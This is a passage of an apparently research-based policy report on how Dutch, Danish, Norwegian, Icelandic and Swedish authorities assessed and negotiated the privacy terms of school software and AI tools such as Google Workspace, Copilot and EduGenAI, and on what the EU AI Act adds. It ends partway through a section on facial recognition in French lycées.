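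The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, wrote to the minister responsible for schools in *Borging privacy in het onderwijs en de inzet van Google G Suite* (2021). It asked for a concrete exit plan and warned that it could ban the processing, impose periodic penalties or issue fines. Google and the buyers reached agreement by 8 July, 38 days after the advice.

Organised buyers had obtained better terms on documents and the audit right through negotiation alone. The change on diagnostic data, which Google had resisted most, came only after the regulator had set a date, although the regulator had refused to say whether the buyers' legal analysis was right.

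### What Google accepted and what it kept

Under the July 2021 agreement, Google became a processor for diagnostic and account data in the core services, such as Gmail, Docs and Classroom. It may use the data only when necessary for three purposes, which it cannot change on its own:

- to provide, maintain and improve the services and technical support that the customer subscribes to;
- to find and fix security threats, bugs and other anomalies;
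- to develop, deliver and install updates to those services, including related new functions.

These purposes are still broad, because "improve" and "new functions" allow product development, although only for services the school has bought. Google also remains a controller for seven purposes, when the processing is proportionate, including billing, detecting abuse, complying with the law, internal reporting and planning, and making its infrastructure more efficient. The agreement is much narrower than the earlier terms, but a school would still have to explain to parents why Google uses some pupil data for its own planning.

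Little changed outside the core services. Google remained a controller for 54 additional services, including YouTube, Maps and Search, under a consumer privacy policy with 33 purposes for processing data. It refused to let administrators turn off personalised advertising for everyone, but agreed to change the default for new users. It also promised to develop versions of ChromeOS and the Chrome browser for which it would be a processor.

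### Checking the promises

Google had until 31 December 2022 to deliver all the measures and sent its documentation that month. The researchers then found the work incomplete. An internal memo from the Dutch education ministry, *Informeren Tweede Kamer over DPIA op Google Workspace for Education* (Ministerie van OCW, 2023), lists ten open points. The Working Group on Digital Education counts risks instead, and reports that Google had not adequately resolved six of nine. Without this check, schools would have had only a signed agreement and Google's assurance that it had complied.

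On 7 March 2023 the regulator intervened again, sending a letter that asked for an answer by 15 May on whether schools could lawfully use Google's products in the coming school year. Ten days later, Google agreed to a new plan with everything due by 9 June, after the regulator's deadline. According to the memo, the regulator took note of the plan after the ministry had explained what would happen if schools had to stop using the products.

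SURF and SIVON did not advise schools to stop using Google Workspace while the ten points were open. They relied on the new agreement with Google, according to PO Council's *Google Workspace DPIA* (2023), a notice from the association of primary school boards. This response was softer than in 2021, when unsolved high risks led to advice to phase the product out. About 3,000 primary and 500 secondary schools were using it, and a supplier may reasonably doubt that anyone will make so many schools change software while fixes are under way.

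Google delivered on 9 June, and Education Minister Robbert Dijkgraaf wrote to parliament that the risks were no longer high (Rijksoverheid, 2023). His conclusion, which the state's lawyer supported, took into account measures Google had yet to take as well as those it had already taken. The Working Group says the regulator confirmed the result, but Dijkgraaf wrote only that the regulator had been informed and wanted the remaining issues dealt with promptly.

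Those remaining issues concerned data transfers outside the EU and five new findings from the researchers' checks. Nas and Terra (2024) re-examined the government edition in *Updated verification report Google Workspace Enterprise* and rated all nine original risks as solved or low. Privacy Company's *Verification research Google Workspace for Education* announced that the schools' edition also had no known high risks if schools took the recommended measures. The cooperatives published this result in June 2024, almost four years after the first DPIA.

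The 2024 report also shows the limits of outside checks. Google built a tool that shows administrators telemetry from only the previous 24 hours, and they must ask Google for anything older. In one public notice, Google still said it might use diagnostic data to recommend related products, which the Dutch contract forbids. The researchers rated this a low risk because the contract prevails over the notice, but schools in countries without such a contract would have only the notice to rely on.

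### What schools still had to set themselves

The result of the negotiations depended on work in each school. SIVON's *Continuing to use Google Workspace for Education?* (2021) told school boards to change the technical settings, accept the new terms through a link Google would email to administrators, and write their own DPIA. A school that missed the email did not get the agreement. SIVON also advised checking the settings regularly, because new releases could change them.

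By 2024 Privacy Company recommended that schools:

- choose the setting for pupils under 18, which has the most privacy-friendly defaults;
- block the additional services, including YouTube and Search;
- store documents and messages in the EU;
- encrypt video calls with keys held by the school if people will discuss matters such as health or religion;
- switch on extra security for access to personal data;
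- avoid asking Google for help outside EU office hours, and refuse help from staff outside the EU;
- complete their own DPIA, including the legal basis for each use of children's data.

Only the paid editions let a school store its documents in the EU, so a school with the free edition cannot follow the whole list. Blocking YouTube also makes it harder to use videos in lessons, though teachers can reduce this problem by embedding chosen videos in Classroom or Slides. A competent administrator can manage the settings, but the DPIA requires legal judgment that many primary schools do not have.

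### Dutch and Danish terms for the same product

In June 2023, KL sent the Danish regulator its final account of the municipalities' terms with Google. Google was completing its delivery to the Dutch that month. The Danish and Dutch terms differed considerably.

| | Dutch schools | Danish municipalities |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and messages in Workspace | Google is processor | Google is processor |
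| Diagnostic data in Workspace | Google is processor, apart from seven listed purposes of its own | Google is controller |
| Improving products with diagnostic data | Mainly the services the school subscribes to | Workspace and other Google cloud services the municipality uses (draft clause) |
| ChromeOS and the Chrome browser | Processor version from August 2023 | Google is controller, under consumer terms |

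This difference is weak evidence that buying power itself matters, because the Dutch and Danish buyers were in similar positions. Google supplied about half the primary schools in the Netherlands, and the Danish order covered more than half the municipalities. Each group had a single negotiator, and neither could easily replace the product.

Ignorance of the Dutch result does not explain it either. Ministerie van OCW's *Informeren Tweede Kamer over resultaten DPIA Google Workspace for Education* (2023), written in late June, mentions that the Dutch had contacted Denmark. KL could have known by then that Google would agree to act as a processor for diagnostic data.

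A better explanation is that the two groups asked for different things. The Dutch had a technical report that identified diagnostic data as the main problem, and they demanded that Google become a processor for it. KL defended Google's use of the data for product development, and the Danes obtained a concession only in 2024, after their regulator had ruled against that use. Dutch central government also took part in the negotiations. It hardly used Workspace but wanted it as a possible alternative to Microsoft's office software, so Google could win a government contract as well as keep the schools.

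The Dutch terms might not satisfy the Danish regulator, because they also treat product improvement as something the school instructs the supplier to do, and the school needs a legal basis for that instruction. The Dutch regulator has not ruled on whether schools have one, and a country that copied the Dutch contract would have to check it against its own education law.

### Copilot: refusing a product before schools depend on it

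SURF published its DPIA of Microsoft 365 Copilot on 17 December 2024 and advised against using the product for the time being. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, counted four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones in the 213-page report. SURF promised to withdraw the advice if Microsoft took suitable measures against the high risks. The study covered only staff and adult students because Microsoft did not offer the paid education licence to younger pupils, according to VO Council's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024).

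Microsoft answered SLM Rijk, which was negotiating alongside SURF, with a letter making commitments with deadlines. Belghmidi, a Microsoft communications manager, posted the letter online. In it, the company promised a policy by 4 April 2025 on how long it would keep personal data in diagnostic records. It also wrote that it understood SLM would amend the DPIA to show that its concerns had been addressed. This is awkward because other institutions rely on the DPIA, and a negotiator who has promised a better rating in return for concessions has a reason to judge the results generously.

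The 2025 update suggests that the researchers kept their independence. PPC Land dates SURF's revision to 11 September, and four days later Privacy Company reported no high risks, two medium risks and nine low ones. One medium risk was that Copilot may generate inaccurate or incomplete personal data. The other was that Microsoft kept pseudonymised usage data for 18 months, a period the researchers considered excessive. Microsoft had delivered a retention policy, but the researchers did not accept it as a full solution.

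They also wanted more information about filters that block some of Copilot's answers, and options to adjust them. One filter is meant to stop Copilot from judging employees based on workplace messages. It may well protect people, but an institution cannot tell what it removes or why. SURF asked institutions to send it copies of complaints about inaccurate personal data and warned that the medium risks could become high again if Microsoft did too little.

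SURF and SLM Rijk repeated the assessment in spring 2026. According to Kimmijser, who reported the outcome for Microsoft on 27 May, the advice stayed the same, both medium risks remained and Microsoft kept its 18-month limit. This is the supplier's account, but it includes points on which Microsoft did not get its way. By this account, the buyers had still not forced a shorter limit more than a year after Microsoft's deadline.

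Microsoft nevertheless moved faster than Google had, reducing four high risks within nine months. The published accounts of the talks mention no deadline from a regulator. The most likely reason for the speed is that few institutions depended on Copilot yet, so most could easily follow advice not to use it, and each month of negative advice delayed Microsoft's sales. This is more encouraging for AI tools that schools have not yet bought than for AI features added to software they already use.

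### Gemini and EduGenAI

Google has built its equivalent assistant, Gemini, into Workspace. SURF and SIVON do not appear to have published an assessment of Gemini for schools comparable to the Copilot one. Google offers customers a guide to preparing their own DPIAs as controllers, but a school that relies on the guide would start from the supplier's description, as the Austrian ministry did.

The Dutch education sector is also building its own alternative, EduGenAI, developed by SURF with the education programme Npuls. It gives users access to several language models, some in SURF's data centre and others in commercial clouds. It is designed to remove IP addresses and other identifiers before a question goes to an outside model, mask personal data in the text, and store the chat history on the user's device by default. Institutions can restrict users to the models that SURF hosts.

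Privacy Company's *New DPIA on EduGenAI* (2025) identified twelve data protection risks and predicted that all of them will be low if SURF meets a long list of development goals and institutions help test the results. The product was unfinished, and the researchers could not yet test the accuracy of its answers or their effect on human rights. SURF both developed the product and commissioned the assessment. This let the researchers influence the design early, but it meant that nobody was negotiating against the supplier.

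EduGenAI is too small to replace the commercial assistants soon. Utrecht University's *EduGenAI* (2026) described it in February as a pilot for teachers, support staff and a limited number of students in vocational and higher education. In May, the University of Groningen's *UG Explores Possibilities of EduGenAI* (2026) reported trials in two programmes. Microsoft claims that Copilot is the only AI product in the Netherlands with a full DPIA, but EduGenAI has one too, unless "full" means that someone has tested the finished product.

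### The European Commission as a customer

The European Commission also had to renegotiate with Microsoft, and it had more bargaining power than any group of schools. In March 2024, the European Data Protection Supervisor found that the Commission's Microsoft 365 contract was too vague and that the Commission had not sufficiently protected data sent outside the EU. The Supervisor gave the Commission until 9 December 2024 to stop transfers to Microsoft and its sub-processors in countries without adequate protection, and to bring its use of Microsoft 365 into line with the law.

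The Commission and Microsoft both challenged the decision in the EU's General Court, but they also changed their contract. In July 2025 the Supervisor closed the case. By then the Commission had specified the types of data and the purposes, had bound Microsoft and its sub-processors to documented instructions, and had limited who outside the EU could receive data and for what purposes. The Supervisor encouraged other EU institutions that use the product to take similar measures.

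As in the Danish case, the order went to the customer, here the Commission, and the supplier's contract changed. The Commission also negotiated terms for a group of institutions, as the Dutch customer did. Its success is poor evidence that an ordinary school authority could do the same, because the Commission employs its own specialist lawyers and Microsoft has strong reasons to keep the institution that proposes EU technology law as a customer. The case mainly shows that the vague terms were not technically necessary, since Microsoft could make them specific once a customer had to insist.

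### Where the method stops working

A country needs money, expertise and patience to repeat the Dutch work, and the supplier does not have to offer it the same terms. In Flanders, the regional data protection regulator (VTC, 2023) wanted someone with the authority to bind Google legally to confirm the company's promises to a body representing the school boards, and did not consider an email to the regulator enough. Flanders had a regulator and expert support, but it still had to ask Google for promises that the Netherlands already had in a contract.

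Central governments also repeat one another's work. Økonomistyrelsen's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), the Danish state's assessment of Copilot, is 245 pages long and came out more than a year after SURF's. Some repetition is necessary because the law, the settings and the use differ, but much of the technical analysis would be the same in Denmark and the Netherlands.

A common format for DPIAs could reduce the duplication. The European Data Protection Board has drafted a template, and *EDPB DPIA Template consultation* (Gelpke, Brugman and Kornilova, 2026) contains comments that SURF's vendor compliance team sent to the Board. A shared template would make it easier to reuse another country's findings, but it would not extend that country's contract to anyone else.

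A good Dutch assessment can help a supplier sell in other countries. Crandall and Smit (2026), in *Google Cloud confirmed to offer a safer choice*, used the Dutch government's DPIA of Google Cloud to promote the product to public bodies across the EU. This wider commercial value may give Dutch negotiators extra leverage. The publicity could also mislead schools in other countries, since the result may depend on contract terms and settings that they do not have.

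Products also change after researchers have assessed them. Two months after the July 2021 agreement, Google ended the automatic logout that had protected pupils who opened YouTube from their school accounts, and schools had to block YouTube to get the same protection. The five new findings of 2023 came partly from product development. SURF and SIVON now meet Google's education team every month, which is a sensible response, but it is a permanent expense and requires a central buyer.

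The strongest limit on buyers' influence is that most Dutch schools cannot leave Google or Microsoft. *Afhankelijkheid en autonomie* (de Moor, Boiten and colleagues, 2025), a study for the education ministry, found that most school boards use Google Workspace for teaching and nearly all use Microsoft 365 for administration. Other products can replace single applications but not a whole suite, and the school boards interviewed for the study were unlikely to switch on their own.

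Universities, by contrast, could switch more easily. In July 2021 parts of four Dutch universities and four universities of applied sciences used Google's suite, and half of these eight expected to stop that year. The ministry counted one higher education institution still using it in 2023. Schools stayed with their suppliers, and the better contract gave them another reason to do so. The researchers rated Google and Microsoft well on compliance, security and efficiency, but found that dependence on them threatened the autonomy of school boards.

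### Carrying the method over to the AI Act

Public buyers of AI can already use standard contract terms. In March 2025, a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published the current version of the EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement, building on clauses that the City of Amsterdam had developed for algorithms. There is one set of clauses for high-risk systems and a lighter set for other AI systems that may affect people's rights or safety. The lighter set would suit adaptive tutoring software if it remains outside the high-risk list.

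The clauses for high-risk systems turn most of the provider's duties under the AI Act into promises to the buyer. The supplier must manage risks, examine its data for bias, supply documentation and instructions, enable logging and human oversight, and meet agreed levels of accuracy and robustness. It must also correct defects, help the buyer explain the system's decisions to the people affected, and cooperate with audits. The clauses also cover what the supplier may do with the buyer's data sets. They do not replace a contract on price, liability or personal data, so a school would still need a processing agreement under the GDPR.

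With these clauses, a school could act on a breach without waiting for a market surveillance authority. If a grading tool marks pupils with a second language less accurately than the contract allows, for example, the school could demand a repair or end the contract. However, the clauses are voluntary, and a supplier with a standard contract can decline them. They also leave more of the work to the buyer than the Dutch method does.

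| Step in the Dutch method | What the model clauses provide | What buyers must add |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assessment | A right to documentation and audits | Money and people to test the system |
| Regulator's advice | Nothing | An authority willing to set a date |
| One contract for all | A common text | A central body that negotiates for the schools |
| Verification | A right to check compliance | Repeated tests, including after updates |

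The Dutch negotiations have also achieved more on data handling than on the quality of AI output. Google could largely solve the problem of diagnostic data by accepting a narrower role, publishing documentation and changing its systems. Copilot's inaccurate answers about people remained a medium risk after three assessments, and the researchers could not test accuracy in EduGenAI. Accuracy and bias are the main concerns with a tool that grades essays. A central buyer would have to test the tool on work by pupils of different ages and language backgrounds, compare its marks with those of several teachers, and repeat the test when the supplier changes the model. Nobody has yet shown that the cooperatives can do this or that suppliers will fix the problems the tests find.

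Buyers have more leverage if they act early. The Working Group recommended settling privacy requirements when choosing software rather than in later talks, and the Copilot case supports this. Schools should be able to put the clauses into a tender for a separate grading or exam monitoring product while several companies still want the contract. But if Google or Microsoft adds a grading feature to an existing suite, there may be no tender, and schools would be in the same weak negotiating position as before.

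The first real test would be a joint purchase of a high-risk tool by SIVON, SURF or a similar body that uses the clauses and publishes test results from before and after the supplier's repairs. The method would carry over if the supplier fixed the product for all its customers and then gave a school authority in another country the same contract on request.

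## Do schools carry out the assessments the law requires? Norway and Iceland

SIVON negotiated one contract with Google for Dutch schools, but each school board still had to write its own DPIA. In Denmark, the regulator concluded that municipalities could have avoided the Chromebook affair by doing their assessments before buying. Both cases concerned a few products from two very large suppliers. Schools also use textbooks with logins, maths websites, drawing apps and other tools teachers have found useful. In 2025, Norway's data protection authority asked municipalities about all of these.

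### Norway's letters to 50 municipalities

Norway's data protection authority, like Denmark's, is called Datatilsynet. Kristin Skolt, one of its legal advisers, explained in *Personvernet i skolen under lupen* (2025) that the authority feared many municipalities did not know which personal data their teaching tools processed, had not analysed the risks properly and lacked contracts with suppliers. In spring 2025 it sent questions about specific GDPR duties to 50 municipalities across the country, about one in seven. It then visited four of them, according to its press release, or five, according to its annual report, to see how they met those duties in practice. Each visit was to the municipal leadership and a school.

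According to Datatilsynet's *Funn fra tilsyn med personvernet i skolen* (2025), the inspection covered everything schools use for teaching, free or paid, including publishers' digital textbooks, iPad apps, Google search, YouTube and the exercise app Strava.

The regulator found hundreds of tools that had never been assessed. It gave no total or percentage, and the municipalities' answers may not have allowed one, because the same tools were also missing from their records of how they process personal data. Many municipalities understood "personal data" too narrowly. If an official believes that a maths website holds no personal data because it identifies pupils only by username, the website is left out of the records, and nobody asks what the supplier does with the pupils' answers.

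Often a head teacher or an individual teacher chose the tool, not the municipality, so whether anyone assessed it depended on who chose it. Many municipalities had also given technical responsibility to teachers and heads without sufficient IT skills. Municipalities that shared an IT service with their neighbours more often had written routines and qualified staff, which suggests that small size is part of the problem.

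Many municipalities treated a tool as safe because pupils could log in to it through Feide, the national login service for education. A Feide login confirms who the pupil is but gives no information about what the supplier does with the data. These officials accepted the login as a sign of approval in place of an assessment, whereas critics of the Danish and Austrian arrangements might expect them to copy a supplier's text into one.

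Few municipalities in the sample had thought about suppliers using pupils' data for their own purposes, and most had not taken adequate measures against it. The Danish regulator had ruled against 53 municipalities on this issue more than a year earlier, but its well-publicised order had evidently not changed what most municipalities in the sample did.

These findings are probably not too harsh, since they rest mainly on the municipalities' own answers, and municipalities have good reason to present themselves well to their regulator. They are less reliable as a national estimate because the regulator did not publish how it picked the 50 municipalities.

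In another case, the same regulator tested six websites for tracking tools, including the site of a children's helpline run by Kristiansand municipality. The site promised full anonymity, but the tests showed that it made information available to Snap and Meta, and the regulator fined the municipality NOK 250,000. The municipality had apparently never tested whether the site kept its promise. Testing a commercial product is harder because the municipality does not control the code.

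### What followed the inspection

Datatilsynet's director, Line Coll, called the findings alarming in her introduction to the regulator's *Årsrapport for 2025*, which she signed in March 2026. The ministry responsible for Datatilsynet submitted the report to parliament in August.

The regulator told municipalities from the start that it wanted to produce guidance, and most of the follow-up has been support. Of the 50 municipalities, 28 asked for a central service to assess the privacy of teaching tools, and more than 20 asked for guidance, examples and templates. The regulator agreed, as it sees no sense in every municipality repeating the same assessment of the same tool. In autumn 2025 Sikt, the state's IT provider for education and research, and the Directorate for Education began to set up a national support service.

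Norway had already centralised part of this work for the largest suppliers. The SkoleSec project, run by the municipalities' association KS, produced a national DPIA of Google's school products and a guide for adapting it locally. *Evaluering av prosjektet Nasjonal DPIA for Google produkter og tjenester i skole* (Agenda Kaupang, July 2024) evaluated that work, and the project went on to prepare a DPIA for Microsoft 365. These central DPIAs do not cover the many small tools where the 2025 inspection found the worst gaps.

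The regulator also studied free websites and apps that pupils use at school, because the inspection had shown that municipalities assess free services less often than paid ones. It planned to publish the results in 2026. The regulator believes the inspection has improved compliance, but this is its own impression, and it has not repeated the questions.

In November 2025, Datatilsynet (2025) announced its next large inspection, which would check all Norwegian municipalities and focus on login security and backups instead. That is a reasonable priority for an authority with 65 employees, twelve of them students working quarter-time, that received 1,848 complaints from individuals in 2025, up from 902 in 2024. But a municipality that ignored the school findings was unlikely to hear about them again in 2026.

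### Iceland's fine for Kópavogur

Iceland's regulator looked at one product in more depth, examining the use of Google Workspace for Education by elementary schools in the country's five largest municipalities. In Kópavogur it also examined the classroom app Seesaw. The investigation was Iceland's part in the European Data Protection Board's coordinated action for 2022. In October 2021 the Board had chosen public bodies' use of cloud services as the topic for national regulators to examine together.

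Its decision on Kópavogur's use of Google, dated 28 November 2023, listed failings under eight headings. EDPB's *Icelandic SA*, an English summary that covers this decision and no later appeal, includes these:

- the municipality had not carried out a DPIA that met the GDPR's requirements;
- its contract with Google did not meet the minimum requirements on processing only under instructions;
- it could not show a specific and legitimate purpose for every operation;
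- it had not ensured that Google collected only necessary data and kept them for a proportionate time;
- it had sent data to the United States without appropriate safeguards.

Google also processed pupils' data for its own purposes. Kópavogur had collected the data to provide education under the compulsory school act, and it could not show that Google's further use was compatible with that purpose. The Danish regulator reached much the same result two months later by asking whether municipalities had a legal basis for passing on the data.

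In several of the failings, the municipality could not demonstrate something that a proper DPIA would have documented. For example, a controller that has never written down why it needs each kind of data cannot show afterwards that it collected no more than necessary. The missing assessment therefore probably explains many of the other failings. Kópavogur is not tiny by Icelandic standards, so its case also weakens the idea that only tiny municipalities fail.

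The authority ordered Kópavogur to comply and fined it ISK 3 million, or EUR 19,907. That is probably less than a municipality would pay a qualified specialist for half a year, so the fine alone gives little financial reason to hire one. But Kópavogur also had to comply with the order, which may well have cost more than the fine.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The AI Act adds a second assessment, which a municipality must complete before it first uses a high-risk system and update if the facts change. Article 27 also covers private bodies that provide public services, which probably include most private schools.

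Helsingør could argue that it needed no DPIA under the GDPR, but under the AI Act the duty to carry out an assessment depends on whether the system is on the high-risk list, regardless of the municipality's own view of the risk. The main exemption is the supplier's, under Article 6(3).

The law prescribes six elements. The table applies them to a tool that proposes marks for essays.

| Required element | What it could mean for an essay marker | Who has the information |
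|---|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | Teachers in the last three years upload essays, see a proposed mark and set the final one | Municipality |
| How long and how often it will use the system | Four graded essays per pupil each school year | Municipality |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | All pupils in those years, with attention to second-language writers and pupils with dyslexia | Municipality |
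| The specific risks of harm to them | Lower marks for work of equal quality, and a lost place at the next school | Supplier for test results, municipality for its own pupils |
| How people will oversee the system | Which teachers check the marks, with how much time and training | Supplier for the instructions, municipality for the staffing |
| What the deployer will do if a risk materialises | Who switches the tool off, who marks the essays again and where a pupil can complain | Municipality |

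Where a DPIA already meets one of these requirements, the new assessment only has to complement it. A good DPIA of the essay marker would describe the process, the pupils and most of the risks, so the municipality would only have to add oversight, frequency of use and complaints. A municipality that never wrote the DPIA saves no work this way. Article 27 also lets a deployer in similar cases rely on an earlier assessment or one made by the provider, so one text could serve all the schools in a municipality that use the tool in the same way.

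Afterwards the municipality must notify the market surveillance authority of the results by submitting a completed template. The Commission's AI Office must write that template as a questionnaire, with an automated tool to make it easier to fill in. The Act itself lists the six elements, so a municipality can prepare its answers without the questionnaire.

A questionnaire should help the municipalities that asked Norway's regulator for templates, but it also makes it easier to produce an assessment without thinking. With an automated form, an official could accept suggested text for every school, or enter "teachers review all marks" even if the teachers don't have time to do so.

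### A municipality with 100 classroom tools

Take a municipality whose schools use 100 digital tools. The numbers that follow are invented, but the order of the work is not.

The municipality first has to find the tools. Its invoices show the paid ones, the login service shows those that pupils open with a school account, and the laptop management system shows installed apps. Only teachers know about the free websites, so the municipality has to ask them. For each tool it should record the supplier, the purpose, whether it contains AI and whether anyone uses its output to make decisions about pupils. The last question matters most, because the answer can differ between two schools that use the same learning assistant.

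Suppose that 70 of the tools contain no AI that matters here and that another 25 offer translation, speech practice or adaptive exercises. On the Commission's draft guidelines these 25 are mostly not high-risk. Five need a closer look:

- an essay marker whose marks count towards the year's grade, which is high-risk;
- software that monitors pupils during online exams, also high-risk;
- a reading test that decides which level of teaching a pupil receives, which is very probably high-risk;
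- a plagiarism check for homework, which is not high-risk;
- a general chatbot that some teachers use to propose marks, where the municipality has to stop the practice or risk becoming the provider.

The municipality would then carry out a deployer's duties for the first three, including a fundamental rights impact assessment for each.

The AI Act requires written assessments for three of the municipality's 100 tools, but the municipality has to list and sort all 100 to find them. If that takes two hours per tool, it needs 200 hours, or five working weeks. If all 357 Norwegian municipalities did the same, they would spend more than 71,000 hours, largely on the same products. The Norwegian regulator argues for doing the common part once, nationally, to avoid this duplication.

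The GDPR already requires controllers to include most of that list in the record they keep of their processing. A municipality with a complete record could sort its tools for the AI Act fairly quickly, but many of those that answered the Norwegian regulator did not have one.

### What municipalities know about their AI

A list also goes out of date, and AI speeds this up. Wien (2026) reported in *Tre av fire har tatt i bruk kunstig intelligens* that three in four Norwegian municipalities have adopted AI, although most make only limited use of it. The figure excludes any AI that municipalities use without knowing it.

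*Advarer om ukontrollert KI-bruk i kommunene* (Rognsvåg, 2026) reports that the Norwegian regulator estimated it had received 30 to 40 breach reports about uncontrolled use of AI agents between summer 2025 and summer 2026. These agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, had joined meetings, transcribed them or gained access to sensitive records without approval or a risk assessment. Eirik Gulbrandsen, a special adviser at the regulator, said the problem was that organisations do not know how they use AI.

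Thirty or 40 is few compared with the 3,016 breach reports of all kinds in 2025. But organisations can report only the breaches they notice, so the true number is certainly higher, by an unknown amount.

An inventory based on purchases would miss AI tools that arrive by two of the routes described to Rognsvåg, because nobody decides to buy them. In the first, a participant brings the transcription app ReadAI to an online meeting. Everyone there receives an email with the recording, and those who click through become users and take the app into their own later meetings. At the University of Oslo, 59 people were using it, and the follow-up revealed that about 17,000 staff and students could give unapproved suppliers access. In the second, the free version of Microsoft's Copilot appears in the Edge browser, and employees assume they may use it. One organisation reported that Copilot could read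 and summarise documents in its case and archive system. The regulator now advises organisations to check what new functions arrive with Microsoft's security updates.

These cases concern offices and meetings, and the reports do not single out schools. But a teacher has the same browser as a caseworker and often more freedom to choose tools.

In Denmark, Datatilsynet's *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (1 December 2026) reports that employees of public bodies and companies had put citizens' data into publicly available AI tools against internal rules, in most cases after their employer had issued guidelines and told staff about them. The regulator now wants organisations that handle a lot of personal data to add technical barriers and check whether they work, for instance by logging AI use and taking samples. A municipal rule against marking essays with a chatbot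 would probably fail in the same way if the municipality did nothing else to enforce it.

Its inspection of Kerteminde, a Danish municipality, gives a more favourable picture. After press coverage, the regulator asked in June 2026 whether the municipality had assessed the risks of its AI use beforehand. Kerteminde had made an overall risk assessment, limited general AI access on its computers to one product, and banned that product for casework and personal data. The regulator stressed the need for suitable safeguards, including technical ones where necessary, and closed the case without taking a position on the rest of the risk assessment. The case shows that a municipality can control which AI tools its staff can access, but it is much weaker evidence of the assessment's quality. An authority that receives hundreds of fundamental rights impact assessments may have time to do little more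 than check that they exist.

Outsiders know even less. Computerworld's *Kun hvert fjerde kortlagte danske AI-projekt har en offentligt kendt leverandør* (2026) reported, under the heading of public IT, that only one in four Danish AI projects in a recent mapping had a publicly known supplier. The bodies running the projects may well know their suppliers, but parents, journalists and other municipalities considering the same product often cannot find out. They therefore cannot reuse an assessment or warn each other about a fault. The AI Act's database should improve this for high-risk systems in public bodies, but only if they are registered.

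### Fewer tools and better documents

Compliance with the AI Act may still be better than the Norwegian and Icelandic record suggests. The inspection in Norway covered Strava and digital textbooks, which will never need a fundamental rights impact assessment. Most municipalities will have only a handful of high-risk tools, and many of these will be expensive systems that the administration buys centrally after a tender. A head teacher is unlikely to introduce exam monitoring without much thought. Kópavogur had to work out what Google did with pupils' data, whereas the supplier of a high-risk system must provide detailed instructions for use. Writing three assessments on a standard form from good material is far easier than writing a hundred from privacy notices.

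This argument is convincing for separate products sold for grading, admissions or monitoring. For these products, the Norwegian figures probably overstate how often municipalities will fail to do the assessment, and a municipality that skips it will have little excuse.

It is much weaker for tools that nobody buys for a high-risk purpose. An update may add a grading function to a classroom suite, or a teacher may start marking with a free chatbot. Norwegian municipalities did worst with free, locally chosen tools like these. The supplier of a general chatbot may also not have to give them the documentation required for high-risk systems.

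Good documents can also do harm if schools accept them without reading them. Norwegian municipalities relied on a Feide login as proof of privacy, and the CE mark on a grading tool looks far more official. The mark is better evidence than the login because it is the supplier's own declaration. But it doesn't show whether a tool tested on other pupils' essays will grade 14-year-olds in a particular town fairly, or whether their teachers have time to disagree with it. Four of the six elements in the table depend on the municipality alone.

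### Counting the missing assessments

Regulators under the GDPR mostly learn that a DPIA is missing by asking for it, as Norway's did. They will have more records to check under the AI Act. A supplier knows how many municipalities have bought its essay marker, and each municipality must register its use and send the authority its assessment. An authority could compare these figures in an afternoon. Many registrations but few assessments sent to the authority would mean that schools know which AI systems they use but neglect the paperwork. If the supplier had far more customers than there were registrations, the problem would be that municipalities lack a complete list of their AI systems, and better templates would not help.

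The comparison omits chatbots and free tools, which an authority would have to ask teachers about. Norway could come closest to an answer by sending its 2025 questions to the same 50 municipalities again and adding questions about AI and marking. Norway is outside the EU, and in 2025 its government was still planning how to introduce the AI Act, so the answers might come before the Act's duties apply there. They would show whether the new support service had reduced the number of unassessed tools. This matters because the service addresses a shortage of time and skill that could also hinder compliance with the AI Act.

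Someone would also have to read a sample of the assessments. Details such as the number of second-language pupils, the hours set aside for checking marks and the name of the person who can switch the tool off are hard to copy from elsewhere. If most of the sample includes such details, the optimists are right about schools. If the texts from twenty municipalities match each other and the supplier's brochure, the number of notifications will be weak evidence that schools are assessing the tools themselves.

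## How regulators have treated facial recognition and exam monitoring in education

Exam monitoring software will be high-risk AI, unlike most of the tools in the Norwegian inspection. Regulators in Sweden, Italy and Spain have fined schools and universities under the GDPR for monitoring students or using facial recognition on them. Because these cases involve the kind of product the AI Act regulates, they should be a better guide to how strict authorities will be than cases about email and shared documents.

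Article 9 of the GDPR makes such cases simpler. It prohibits processing biometric data to identify a person uniquely unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A regulator can therefore start by asking which exception the school relies on, without first having to establish what the supplier does with diagnostic data, which took years in Denmark.

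### Sweden: 22 pupils and a camera

Anderstorp upper secondary school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, tried facial recognition for three weeks in late 2018. A camera filmed 22 pupils as they entered the classroom, and software compared the images with photos the school had registered. Infosecurity Magazine's *Facial Recognition Technology Creates a Fine Mess in Sweden* names the supplier as Tieto, a Nordic software company.

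The school board kept the computer offline in a locked cupboard. Guardians gave explicit consent, and teachers recorded attendance in the usual way for pupils who declined. The board expected to save 17,280 hours a year at the school.

The Swedish regulator learned of the trial from the media, opened a case on 19 February 2019 and decided it on 20 August. Datainspektionen's *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019) rejected the consent because pupils depend on the school for grades, student finance and their chances of further study. Schools have a legal duty to record attendance, but no Swedish law expressly allowed them to use biometric data for this. The regulator also considered the method disproportionate, since there are less intrusive ways to check attendance, and noted that the GDPR has no exemption for pilot projects.

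The board had not written a proper DPIA. In its risk assessment, it relied partly on the supplier's account of the security measures and concluded that the sensitive data needed no special assessment. The regulator, now called IMY, fined the board SEK 200,000 (about €20,000) and warned it that further use would probably break the law. This was Sweden's first GDPR fine, according to IMY's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019). The Administrative Court of Appeal in Stockholm rejected the board's appeal in June 2021, according to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021).

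### France: two gates that never opened

The regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur wanted virtual gates that would recognise pupils' faces at the entrances of two lycées, Les Eucalyptus in Nice and Ampère in Marseille. The project was a partnership with the American company Cisco. The council's president asked the French regulator, CNIL, for advice on 20 October 2017, according to a later court claim by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2019). The council authorised the trial on 14 December 2018. Mélenchon, a member of parliament, put the number of volunteers at about 100 pupils in a question to the government, *Caméras biométriques dans des lycées de la région PACA*.

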